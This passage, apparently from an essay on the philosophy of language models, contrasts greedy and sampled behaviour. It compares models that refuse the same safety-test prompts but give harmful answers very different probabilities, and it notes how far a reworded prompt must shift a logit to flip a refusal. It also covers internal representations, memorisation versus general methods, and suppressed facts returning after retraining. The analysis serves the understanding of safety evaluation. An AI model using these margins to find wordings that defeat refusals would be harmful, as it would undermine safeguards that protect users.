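The brain is proposed to sample in order to approximate probabilities, but this reason applies only partly to language models. A model computes its next-token probabilities directly, without sampling. Sampling is needed to approximate the distribution over whole answers, because there are too many to list.

Human responses are noisy, but successive ones resemble each other, with occasional large jumps. The review attributes this pattern to "local sampling", in which the mind moves from one hypothesis to a similar one. Ordinary sampling from a model lacks this structure, because answers sampled separately with fresh seeds are independent of each other. Karan and Du's method, which repeatedly revises part of a draft, is closer to local sampling than ordinary decoding is.

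If noise helps people, it does so by leading them to consider alternatives. A model can do this without noise, by listing and comparing several hypotheses within one greedy answer. The human evidence therefore supports exploring alternatives, but only weakly supports exploring them at random.

### Same greedy answers, different tails

Suppose two models refuse every prompt in a safety test under greedy decoding. On each prompt, model A gives harmful answers a total probability of 0.0001 and model B gives them 0.4. In a million sampled replies to such prompts, A would produce about 100 harmful answers and B about 400,000.

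Describing a model as a program that returns one text per prompt doesn't distinguish A from B on these prompts. That description is still adequate for a product that uses greedy decoding, as long as users send only the tested prompts. The distribution and the function F both distinguish the models, because the probabilities differ. If behaviour belongs to the model and its policy together, A and B behave identically with greedy decoding and very differently with sampling. In terms of dispositions, A and B differ even if neither is ever sampled, just as a sturdy glass differs from a fragile one before either is struck.

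The difference can matter even if no product ever samples. Suppose each model's choice between refusing and complying depends on one token. The difference between the two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log\frac{0.9999}{0.0001} \approx 9.2 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A new wording has to shift this difference by 9.2 to change A's greedy answer, but only by 0.41 to change B's. The probabilities determine the size of the shift needed, but not how often users will find a wording that produces it.

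### Same distribution, different internal workings

Two networks could give identical probabilities for every prompt but compute them differently. Nobody could distinguish them by their outputs, whatever the decoding policy or number of samples. They are the same mathematical function, because a function is defined only by the output it assigns to each input.

Two models with the same output distribution can compute it differently. In principle, one could be a giant table of stored answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for prompts of 100 tokens would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, so a real network has to use a more compact method. Researchers can sometimes identify that method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A simple classifier used the network's internal activations to identify each square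 as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A list of the network's move probabilities would not show that it kept track of the board.

Philosophers disagree about whether such differences matter for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that interpretationists attribute whatever beliefs and desires best explain a system's behaviour, so interpretationists would have to attribute the same ones to both networks. Representationalists also require internal states that represent the world and help produce behaviour in the right way, and only one of the networks might have them. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some accounts include dispositions to form other mental states or to have conscious experiences, so even the networks' dispositions could differ.

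Evaluators never see a model's probabilities for every prompt, so they can only establish that two systems match on the prompts they have tested. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a real network that learned a form of addition. Early in training, it had memorised the practice sums and got them all right, but it did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method. An evaluator who tested only the practice sums would have found perfect accuracy at both stages, however many answers they sampled, but could have told from the network's internal workings which version could do new sums.

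A model's internal workings can also affect how it responds to further training. Two models might give a fact the same low probability, one because it never learned the fact and the other because later training suppressed it. A little more training could restore the fact in the second model but not in the first. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on its output distribution alone to predict how it will behave once others retrain it.
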